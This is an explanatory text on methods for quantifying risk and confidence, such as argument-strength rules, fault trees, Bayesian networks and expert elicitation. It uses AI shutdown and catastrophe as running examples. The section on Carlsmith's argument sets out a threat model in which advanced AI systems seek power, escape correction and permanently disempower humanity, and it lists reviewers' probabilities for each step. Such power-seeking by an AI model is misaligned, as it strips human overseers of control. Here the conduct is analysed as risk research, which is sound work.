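In Assurance 2.0, analysts try to settle every objection before doing any calculation. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that studies how to represent and evaluate debates, instead let unresolved objections count against a claim to varying degrees. In graded argumentation, every argument has a strength between 0 and 1, and a stated rule combines the strengths of the arguments for and against it.

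Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, use a rule called DF-QuAD. It combines two supporters with strengths v₁ and v₂ into v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, and treats attackers the same way. Write v₊ for the combined support, v₋ for the combined attack and v₀ for the base score, which is the argument's strength before any debate. The final strength is

v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (v₊ − v₋) if the support is stronger

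v₀ − v₀ × (v₋ − v₊) otherwise

The claim that a company will shut its system down within a day might have a base score of 0.5. A successful drill supports it with strength 0.8, and an independent authority's control over the switch supports it with strength 0.5. Evidence that executives have previously overruled the protocol attacks it with strength 0.6. The combined support is 0.8 + 0.5 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.65.

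Now somebody replies that those executives have left the company, and this reply has a strength of 0.5. It reduces the objection's strength from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which raises the claim to 0.8.

The 0.8 is not the probability that the shutdown will succeed, because the rule does not tie strengths to how often such claims turn out to be true. The formula for support also multiplies doubts, as in the previous table, and has the same weakness. Ten weak arguments of strength 0.2 combine to 0.89, even if they all restate one point.

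Irwin and colleagues use argument strengths to check whether people's forecasts fit their own arguments, not as probabilities. A participant proposes a forecast, such as a 75% chance that the 2020 Tokyo Olympics will not take place that year. Others give reasons why it should be higher or lower, argue about those reasons, and vote on the supporting and opposing arguments. DF-QuAD converts each participant's votes into strengths for the "increase" and "decrease" reasons. The participant's confidence score, between −1 and 1, is the average strength of the "increase" reasons minus the average strength of the "decrease" reasons.

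The software then blocks any forecast that differs from the proposal in the opposite direction to the score, or by a larger proportion than the score allows. If the proposal is 75% and a participant's score is −0.5, her forecast must be below 75% but no lower than 37.5%. If her forecast is blocked, she can change it, change her votes or add new arguments.

This proportional limit works badly for small probabilities. If the proposal is 1 in 1,000, a participant with the highest possible score can only double it to 2 in 1,000, while a participant with the lowest possible score can cut it to zero. To raise it further, somebody has to open a new debate with a higher proposal.

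Irwin and colleagues tested the method on four past debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The data contained 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments from 242 users. Nobody had voted on arguments in the original debates, so the researchers used text-analysis software to infer about 4,700 votes from the comments. They assigned a neutral 0.5 to any argument that a user hadn't mentioned. The simulation replaced each blocked forecast with the closest permitted one.

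The paper measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The score improved in three debates (0.119 to 0.101, 0.023 to 0.012 and 0.552 to 0.526) and worsened in the fourth (0.174 to 0.216). The paper reports an average reduction of 33%, but the plain average of these four scores falls by only about 1%, from 0.217 to 0.214.

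The method classed 82% of the forecasts as irrational, but most of the votes were neutral by default, so this figure may be weak evidence about the forecasters. The simulation also set each proposal at the average of the forecasts made in that period, so blocking pulled outlying forecasts towards the average. That could improve accuracy whatever the quality of the arguments. Irwin and colleagues call for larger experiments with people.

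### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

Confidence calculations have long been criticised for a lack of testing. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by practising safety engineers. The inventors had usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a comparison with historical cases.

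Graydon and Holloway altered the inputs to those examples. One is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list, which works only if the list is complete. Cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Another example shows a problem with averaging. Two sub-claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an analyst replaces the stronger one with ten smaller claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although confidence in the weak claim is still 50%.

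Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these results. It multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so 0.01% confidence in the list reduces the total to almost nothing. They add that smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence than the whole, and that a very weak sub-claim would fail the logical check before anyone calculated an average.

The reply works for the hazard list. For averaging, it works only if assessors lower their confidence when they split a claim and the logical check catches the weak claim. It also doesn't answer the main criticism, because avoiding someone else's counterexamples doesn't show that a method can predict which systems turn out to be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities in one of their examples as "plucked from the air".

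Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### Giving the numbers a consistent meaning

A single confidence figure doesn't show whether the doubt comes from contrary evidence or from a lack of evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, address this with subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, the usual formula is

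belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

A company that passes all eight of its shutdown drills gets a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. One that passes 80 out of 100 gets a belief of 0.78, a disbelief of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.02. Their belief scores are almost the same, but the first company mainly needs more drills, while the second needs to find out why it failed 20 of its drills.

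The semantics is "compositional" because each part of an argument has a fixed meaning, and these meanings together determine the confidence in the whole. Every claim and piece of evidence has an opinion attached. Every link between a premise and a conclusion needs two more, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. Separate operations handle sub-claims that must all hold, alternatives where one is enough, and several sources of evidence for the same claim.

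In their small example, Herd and colleagues give each link a belief of 0.95 when its premise is true. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top-level claim is only 0.86, and the other 0.14 is uncertainty from the links. With more realistic evidence, the claim gets 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. With no evidence, the result is complete uncertainty, whereas the older rules would return a confidence that a reader could mistake for a sign of danger.

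The example also assumes that a conclusion is certainly false whenever its premise is false, which Herd and colleagues chose as a conservative setting. An assessor of the seven-day shutdown could instead estimate the chance that the company meets the limit despite slow detection, but would need grounds for that estimate, and larger arguments require more such estimates.

Some of the operations also require that the sources of evidence not overlap. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often break this condition, such as when several measurements use the same dataset. They demonstrate the method on an invented argument with invented opinions, so Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence from experiments or historical cases applies to their method too.

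## What happens when a catastrophe is broken into steps with a probability for each?

Every doubtful step in an argument lowers the probability of its conclusion. The steps in the argument for a seven-day shutdown are things that have to go right, so an analyst who adds doubtful steps lowers confidence that the company is safe. In an argument for the danger itself, the steps are things that have to go wrong, so adding more of them lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe and can make the same system look safer.

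### Fault trees, event trees and the chain rule

Safety engineers draw arguments about accidents as trees. A fault tree starts from the accident, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a power cut, and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

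Here is one path through an event tree, with invented figures. A nuclear plant loses grid power once in ten years. The backup generators fail on 1 such occasion in 100, and the staff then fail to restore power in time on 1 occasion in 10. The annual chance of all three is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The calculation uses the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

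The rule is exact and doesn't require the steps to be independent. But each figure has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. The 1 in 10 must be the staff's failure rate when the grid and the generators are both out. If the usual reason for losing both is a flood that also blocks the roads, the staff might fail half the time, and the annual risk would be five times as high.

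Engineers can fill in such a tree when they know how a system's parts fail. Jackson and colleagues, like Feakins and colleagues, doubt that such methods suit AI without a lot of adaptation. Language models are opaque and work in open-ended settings, and their output can hide their errors.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the chain rule to a catastrophe with no past cases. He worries that power helps with almost any aim, so a capable AI system with aims its makers didn't intend would have a reason to take power from people. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and accurately represent how gaining power would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

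Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps are true, and all of them refer to the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability | Running product | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems without these properties may do the work |
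| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act first |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain and correct the failures |
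| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The future the AI systems create may turn out to be good |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. He warns readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he used low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

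In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, without saying which steps had changed. Faster AI progress alone can't easily explain the increase, because even if APS systems were certain by 2070, multiplying his other five probabilities would give only 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about catastrophes that the six steps don't cover.

### What the reviewers disputed

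Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the argument and give their own figures. Twelve of these reviews are public. Their totals range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and six are at 2% or below.

The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of five reviewers: the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

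| | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
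| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the engineer both estimate 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070, but thinks enormous damage is almost certain if they are built and misaligned. The engineer expects the systems to be built, but also expects warnings and corrections to prevent most of the damage. News of rapid AI progress should therefore alarm Wallace far more than the engineer, but nobody could tell that from the two totals alone.

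Most of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two steps. Thorstad wanted a better argument that planning systems would tend to seek power, and he was sceptical that humanity could lose power permanently. His figures for those steps are 400 times and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's. Garfinkel also questioned the claim about power-seeking, and thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose overall estimate was 0.5%, gave the last step only 50%, because systems that escaped correction might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones.

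A range this wide makes the 5% nearly useless as a measurement of the risk. The breakdown is still useful because it divides the disagreement about catastrophe into narrower questions, such as whether developers can train power-seeking out of a system, and some of those can be tested by experiment.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he stated. He objected partly to the form of the argument, which he suspected produces answers that are too low.

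Yudkowsky had named that problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at 2%, close to the 1.6% that results from a 50% chance at each stage. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% each would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. The article allows that the original 2% may have been reasonable, since Trump's win surprised many people. But it argues that a candidate who has already survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the last two stages should have been given much more than 50% each.

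Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the reviewer whose total was above 77%, made the same criticism of Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a middling probability, which pushes the answer for n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the topic. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. When Soares tested his own estimates, he got 77% with a three-step version of the argument and 69% with quick guesses for all six steps, though he had not changed his mind about anything in between.

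Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how likely humanity would be to keep power even after AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith put the chance at 60%. Soares thinks few systems would be able to do that much harm but unable to take over, so a world that reaches the fourth step has probably reached the fifth. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering revising his estimate for this reason. They still differed on how people would respond to a disaster that fell short of a takeover. Soares pointed to the weak response to COVID-19, and Carlsmith to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

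A chain also leaves out every route to catastrophe that skips one of its steps. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound. The missing routes would have to make up half of the total danger to double his estimate, and he doubts they come close to that.

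Soares went further and broke survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. Suppose survival until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Moderate estimates now lead to pessimism, because survival is the outcome that needs every step to go right. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't clearly need all three conditions. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

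He also defended long arguments in general. Some outcomes require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning, and combining them into one or two steps hides how unlikely they are. His own three-step version (65%, 35% and 20%) gives 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

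The chain rule holds for any number of steps, so counting them can't settle the dispute. A low answer is wrong only if the conditional probabilities are too low or the chain omits other routes to catastrophe. The objection is a good reason to check for both errors, but Soares also gives separate arguments about AI, which he needs to get from 5% to 77%.

### A shared cause

People often fail to condition properly because they overlook something that makes several steps likely at once. Suppose governments and companies may be much worse at handling AI than they appear, and this hidden condition has a 10% chance of being true. Three things must go wrong for a catastrophe: a company releases a dangerous system, nobody acts on the early warnings, and the authorities fail to contain the damage. Each has a 91% chance if the hidden condition holds and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance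 of each one is

0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.10

An assessor who considers the steps one at a time would write down 10% for each and multiply them to get 0.1%. The correct calculation is

0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.075

The true chance is about 7.5%, or 75 times higher.

| | If the steps were independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10% | 10% |
| Ignored warnings, given release | 10% | 82.9% |
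| Failed containment, given both | 10% | 90.9% |
| All three | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| At least one | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The release of a dangerous system is evidence for the hidden condition, raising its probability from 10% to 91%. That is why the next two figures are so high. They would look far too high to anyone who hadn't first assumed that the release had happened.

Carlsmith agreed that he should look for causes of this kind and suggested general incompetence and very rapid AI progress as candidates. He saw less reason to connect every step. For instance, how hard it is to align an AI system seems to have little to do with how soon somebody builds one.

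### Listing many routes

Adding up ways for a catastrophe to happen can lead to the opposite error from the one in chains, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues. Suppose a writer describes ten independent routes to disaster, each with a vivid story, and a reader gives each one a 5% chance because that seems modest. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the answer should have been under 10%.

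In the table above, the shared cause raises the chance that all three failures happen but lowers the chance that at least one does, from 27.1% to 12.7%, because the failures tend to happen together. Someone who ignores a shared cause will therefore underestimate the probability of a catastrophe that requires every failure and overestimate the probability of one that any single failure could cause.

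### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network writes the dependence into the model. It is a diagram in which each circle, or node, stands for an uncertain fact, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product

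P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ given its parents) × … × P(Xₙ given its parents)

The example with the shared cause has four nodes, with an arrow from the hidden condition to each of the three failures. It needs seven numbers: the 10% probability of the hidden condition, and the probability of each failure with and without that condition. A full table covering every combination of the four yes-or-no facts would need 15.

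An analyst can also use a network to reason backwards, from effects to causes. If a long period passes and no company releases a dangerous system, the chance of the hidden incompetence falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance that people would ignore warnings from 10% to 1.9%. If a regulator blocks the release instead, people's competence hasn't changed, so both figures stay at 10%. An analyst who confuses the two cases will wrongly conclude that the regulation improved people's judgement.

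Jackson and colleagues recommend networks partly because they show how one stage depends on another, and because new evidence, such as results from tests of AI systems, can be used to update the estimates. Their main reservations are about size, since a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents can need 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts find it hard to give even a few good ones.

Somebody also has to decide which arrows to draw. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) recounts an experiment in which thirteen European research groups received the same data on fallout from Chernobyl and separately modelled how much radioactive caesium people had absorbed. One group's predictions for 1989 were nearly perfect, but another's were too low because it had wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. The article also describes British models of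 COVID-19 that left out agency staff who could carry the virus between the care homes where they worked. More precise probabilities elsewhere in those models could not have made up for this omission.

### Building the networks by hand and by machine

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) has used modelling software to map arguments about AI. One demonstration included Carlsmith's argument as the "inside view", meaning an estimate built from the details of how the catastrophe would happen. It also included "outside view" estimates, which don't rely on those details, and weighted each estimate.

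Making such maps by hand is slow, so a successor called AMTAIR uses language models to extract them from written arguments. The software first picks out the claims and the links between them, which a person can check, and then adds the probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis behind the project, presents a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and names Carlsmith's argument as the main complex case the prototype extracts.

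This shows that the software can produce a usable network from a text whose author has already numbered the premises and attached probabilities to them. Most writing about AI risk is less orderly. *Discussion*, a later chapter, gives the example of a sentence stating that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic pressure to neglect safety makes technical solutions look insufficient. A reader sees that the second point counts against the first, but the software may record them as unrelated claims because it depends on explicit wording to find links. Sometimes extraction fails because the text is ambiguous in a way human readers had missed, and the failure alerts the analyst to the problem.

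According to the chapter, the software will probably have other problems, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes early in a document or to a writer's claimed expertise. The chapter leaves for future work both systematic attempts to break the software and tests of whether its networks improve anyone's judgement, so nobody yet knows how often the software gets an argument right.

Copied numbers need checking as well. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists Carlsmith's premises, attributing the list to MTAIR, with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These aren't the figures in his report, and they multiply to 6.4%, not the 5% the chapter gives. A reader who saw only the finished diagram couldn't notice the mismatch, though it isn't evidence that the software misread his report.

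AMTAIR handles shared causes by adding a node for them. "AI research culture", for example, could influence both how fast capabilities advance and how much companies spend on safety. But the analyst has to think of any shared cause that isn't mentioned in the text.

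## How are probabilities obtained from experts and combined?

Every step in a chain like Carlsmith's needs a probability, and so does every entry in a Bayesian network's tables. Carlsmith supplied his own figures, but an analyst who wants more than one person's opinion can elicit probabilities from a panel of experts.

Experts are very good at judging probabilities in some fields. American weather forecasters have a lot of data, practise every day and soon find out whether it rained. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that their judgements have been more accurate than the available statistical methods for certain kinds of weather. Experience alone isn't enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but when researchers asked them how often certain hands come up, they were no better calibrated than other people, meaning that their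 stated probabilities matched the real frequencies no more closely. The researchers suspected that the dealers had no reason to pay attention.

Nobody gets feedback on forecasts of human extinction. Even for smaller disasters, if a government acts on an expert's warning, the expert never learns what would have happened otherwise. Wright and colleagues conclude that without feedback or an outside check, an analyst can only make sure that estimates are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Coherent estimates can still be wrong. In one of their experiments, probabilities calculated from people's estimates of the parts were no better calibrated than their direct estimates of the whole. They also reviewed nine comparisons of how experts and lay people judge hazards, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

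### Four protocols

Whatever the procedure, the analyst must first write questions that every expert will understand the same way. "How likely is a late shutdown?" is a bad question, because one expert may imagine an ordinary week and another a week when hackers are attacking the company. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, warns that results vary needlessly when experts assume different background conditions. The four best-known protocols differ mainly in when the experts hear one another's reasons and who produces the final number.

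In the Delphi method, the experts never meet. Each one answers a questionnaire privately, usually with reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts can then criticise the reasons in writing and revise their estimates. This repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are finished, and the facilitator reports the median or the mean. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a better-known colleague. Early Delphi studies asked for a single best guess of each quantity. Aspinall points out that this doesn't show how uncertain the expert is.

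IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The protocol came largely out of conservation biology, which Beard and colleagues credit with important innovations in elicitation. Each expert first investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. For an uncertain quantity, each also states how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for reasons and counterexamples and looks for misunderstandings of the question. Afterwards each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion serves only to inform their second estimates.

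The Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, asks experts to agree on one probability distribution. They review a shared file of evidence, make private judgements, and then explain and challenge them face to face before choosing the distribution as a group. Since they may still disagree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The group judges the arguments instead of using an averaging formula, so an expert with a bad argument can have no influence on the result. But outspoken experts can have too much, and the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

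Roger Cooke's classical model, developed at Delft University of Technology, weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the analyst can check. The experts may discuss the problem beforehand but make their estimates separately. Analysts often ask them to write down their reasons, but the reasons don't affect the weights.

### Cooke's scores

The checkable questions are called seed questions, and they should resemble the ones the analyst really wants answered. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Call these p₁ to p₄, and let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the true answers that fall into each interval. The mismatch between the two is

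D = s₁ × ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + … + s₄ × ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some mismatch by luck. The calibration score is the chance that such an expert would do at least this badly over N seed questions:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2 × N × D)

Here χ² is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for the size of chance mismatches.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the second score rewards precision. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this range that an expert's four intervals take up, her information score on that question is

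p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) + … + p₄ × ln(p₄ ÷ r₄)

The analyst averages this over all questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight. With such a cut-off, an expert gets her best expected score in the long run only by stating what she believes.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions. For simplicity, each expert's 90% band (from her 5% value to her 95% value) is always centred on her 50% value, which is the midpoint of the range.

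| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Share of range in 90% band | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 0.55 | 82.0% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.95 | 17.9% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 15% | 1.40 | 0.03% |

About two of the 20 answers should fall outside a 90% band. Expert A has three outside, which could easily be bad luck. Expert C has ten, which is almost certainly overconfidence, and her precise answers can't make up for it. Aspinall reports that with ten experts and 20 seed questions, calibration scores typically differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three.

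The analyst now asks the experts how long the AI company in the earlier example would take to shut its system down. A's answer implies a 10% chance that it would take more than seven days, B's implies 4% and C's implies 0.1%. The weighted average is 8.9%, compared with 4.7% if all three experts had equal weight.

The weights also depend on a setting called the power of the calibration test. Lowering it to a third means replacing N with N ÷ 3 in the formula, as if there had been fewer seed questions. In the example, with the experts' answers unchanged, this reduces the ratio of A's calibration score to C's from about 6,000 to about 12, and the pooled estimate falls from 8.9% to 6.3%.

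The test also provides little evidence of how well an expert judges very small probabilities. Twenty questions can show that her 90% bands are too narrow. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 questions, with no failures, to show that the truth exceeds her "1 in 10,000" limits no more often than she claims. Anyone who gives A more weight on a one-in-a-million question is assuming that good judgement about ordinary ranges carries over to very small probabilities.

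### The Montserrat volcano

In 1976, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe showed signs of unrest, and the authorities evacuated the population for several months. The scientists quarrelled in public, no major eruption followed, and volcanology lost much of its credibility. Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo later proposed that volcanologists use Cooke's method in a crisis. They soon had a chance to try it when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active in July 1995 after about 400 quiet years.

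The monitoring team hurriedly wrote a few seed questions, including what percentage of volcano deaths worldwide are due to pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash) and what the published cost of a well-known evacuation was. The team meant the questions to test judgement about hazards more than scholarship. Over the next decade, nearly all of the more than 70 scientists and technical staff who worked on the monitoring took part in elicitations.

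From the first months, the team elicited probabilities for an event tree, with branches for whether the eruption would stop, continue building a lava dome or explode, and which parts of the island the flows would reach. Published versions of the tree gave single probabilities because the scientists thought uncertainty ranges would confuse the public. They kept the ranges for their own discussions and for computer simulations of possible casualties. In 2001, one such analysis estimated how far the risk would fall if the authorities moved the exclusion zone boundary further from the volcano, and compared that risk with the risks from hurricanes and earthquakes.

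At full power, the calibration test gave the best-scoring person 48,000 times the weight of the worst. At half power the ratio was 174 to 1, and at a third it was 27 to 1. Aspinall acknowledges that people find the smaller differences in weight easier to accept. Reducing the power also widened the group's combined range, because low-scoring members with extreme opinions counted for more. He considers this a cautious way to represent the disagreement. In a similar compromise, analysts in a study of British dams set the test so that at least six of the eleven experts kept some weight. The results differed only modestly from those of the fully optimised version.

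Such choices weaken the claim that the weights are an objective measure of expertise. But the procedure had benefits that don't depend on the weights. It included the views of local technicians, who often knew the eruption more closely than visiting scientists did, and it let people say privately what they might not have said in front of politicians. Aspinall, who had helped to introduce the method, writes that the volcanologists involved all received it favourably. Their approval shows that it was workable in an emergency, but not that its probabilities were accurate.

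Researchers have since used structured expert judgement widely, though rarely for computer security. *SEJ applications* (2022) lists 47 publications on ecosystems and public health, 31 on natural hazards, nine on climate and one on information security.

### Averaging small probabilities

Cooke's model takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. The choice of average seldom matters much for everyday probabilities, but for very small ones it can matter more than the experts' estimates. Suppose three equally weighted experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

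Arithmetic mean: (0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.0034, or about 0.34%

Geometric mean: (0.000001 × 0.0001 × 0.01)^(1/3) = 0.0001, or 0.01%

If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths is about 3.4 million using the first average and 100,000 using the second.

The arithmetic mean follows from the laws of probability if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be that one. With three experts, the overall chance of catastrophe is then a third of each expert's figure, added together. The arithmetic mean also stays consistent when the risks of separate events are added. Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe 1% and a pandemic 0.01%, another gives the reverse, and the two events can't both happen. Both experts agree that the chance of one or the other is 1.01%. The arithmetic means of the separate risks are 0.505% each, which add up to 1.01%.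 The geometric means are 0.1% each, which add up to only 0.2%, about a fifth of the risk on which the experts agree.

The weakness of the arithmetic mean is that one person can determine the result. In the first example, 99% of the mean comes from the expert who said 1 in 100. If she leaves the panel, the average of the other two is about 0.005%, some 67 times lower. The choice of panel members is therefore important. In a forecasting tournament on extinction risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 42% of the subject experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about such risks is common. Only 9% of the superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had done so.

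In a geometric mean, an estimate 100 times higher than the others moves the result by the same factor as one 100 times lower. That makes sense if the experts have the same evidence and understand the problem the same way, but differ in how they turn a vague feeling into a number. If their errors are as likely to multiply the right figure by 100 as to divide it by 100, the geometric mean will cancel them out and the arithmetic mean will be too high.

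A related rule, the geometric mean of the odds, gives the same result whether we apply new evidence before or after combining the experts' probabilities. Suppose the three experts learn something that is 1,000 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to about 0.1%, 9% and 91%, and the arithmetic mean of these is 33%. But updating the original mean of 0.34% on the same evidence gives 77%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the answer is about 9% in either order. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also change the experts' weights, since the most worried expert had the most reason to expect it. Reweighting the experts in this way gives 77% in either order.

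If a single expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever everyone else says. In FRI's tournament, 3% to 6% of the forecasts on each of four extinction questions were zeros, and an analyst had to leave them out to calculate a geometric mean.

For a decision about catastrophe, the arithmetic mean seems the better default when the experts hold different theories of the danger, because the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, can make a serious possibility nearly vanish. The geometric mean is more reasonable when the experts give the same reasons and differ only in their numbers. The analyst needs to ask the experts for their reasons to know which case applies.

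### Anchors, narrow ranges and the answer format

People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when the number is irrelevant, which psychologists call anchoring. The protocols reduce anchoring by collecting each expert's estimates privately before anyone hears the others. In IDEA, experts also give their lowest and highest values before their best guess, so that they don't build the range around it.

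Overconfidence distorts probabilities far more in the tails of a distribution than in the middle. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about a quantity follows a bell curve, but the curve should be twice as wide as she thinks. Her 90% band will contain the truth about 59% of the time, an error that seed questions could reveal. But if she gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the quantity exceeds some level, the true chance is about 3%, or 300 times her estimate.

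Most people also have little feeling for the difference between tiny probabilities. One in 10,000 and one in a million both seem "almost impossible", although the first is a hundred times as likely. Comparisons with familiar events, such as coin tosses, can help. The probability of getting ten heads in a row from a fair coin is about 1 in 1,000, and the probability of getting 20 is about 1 in a million.

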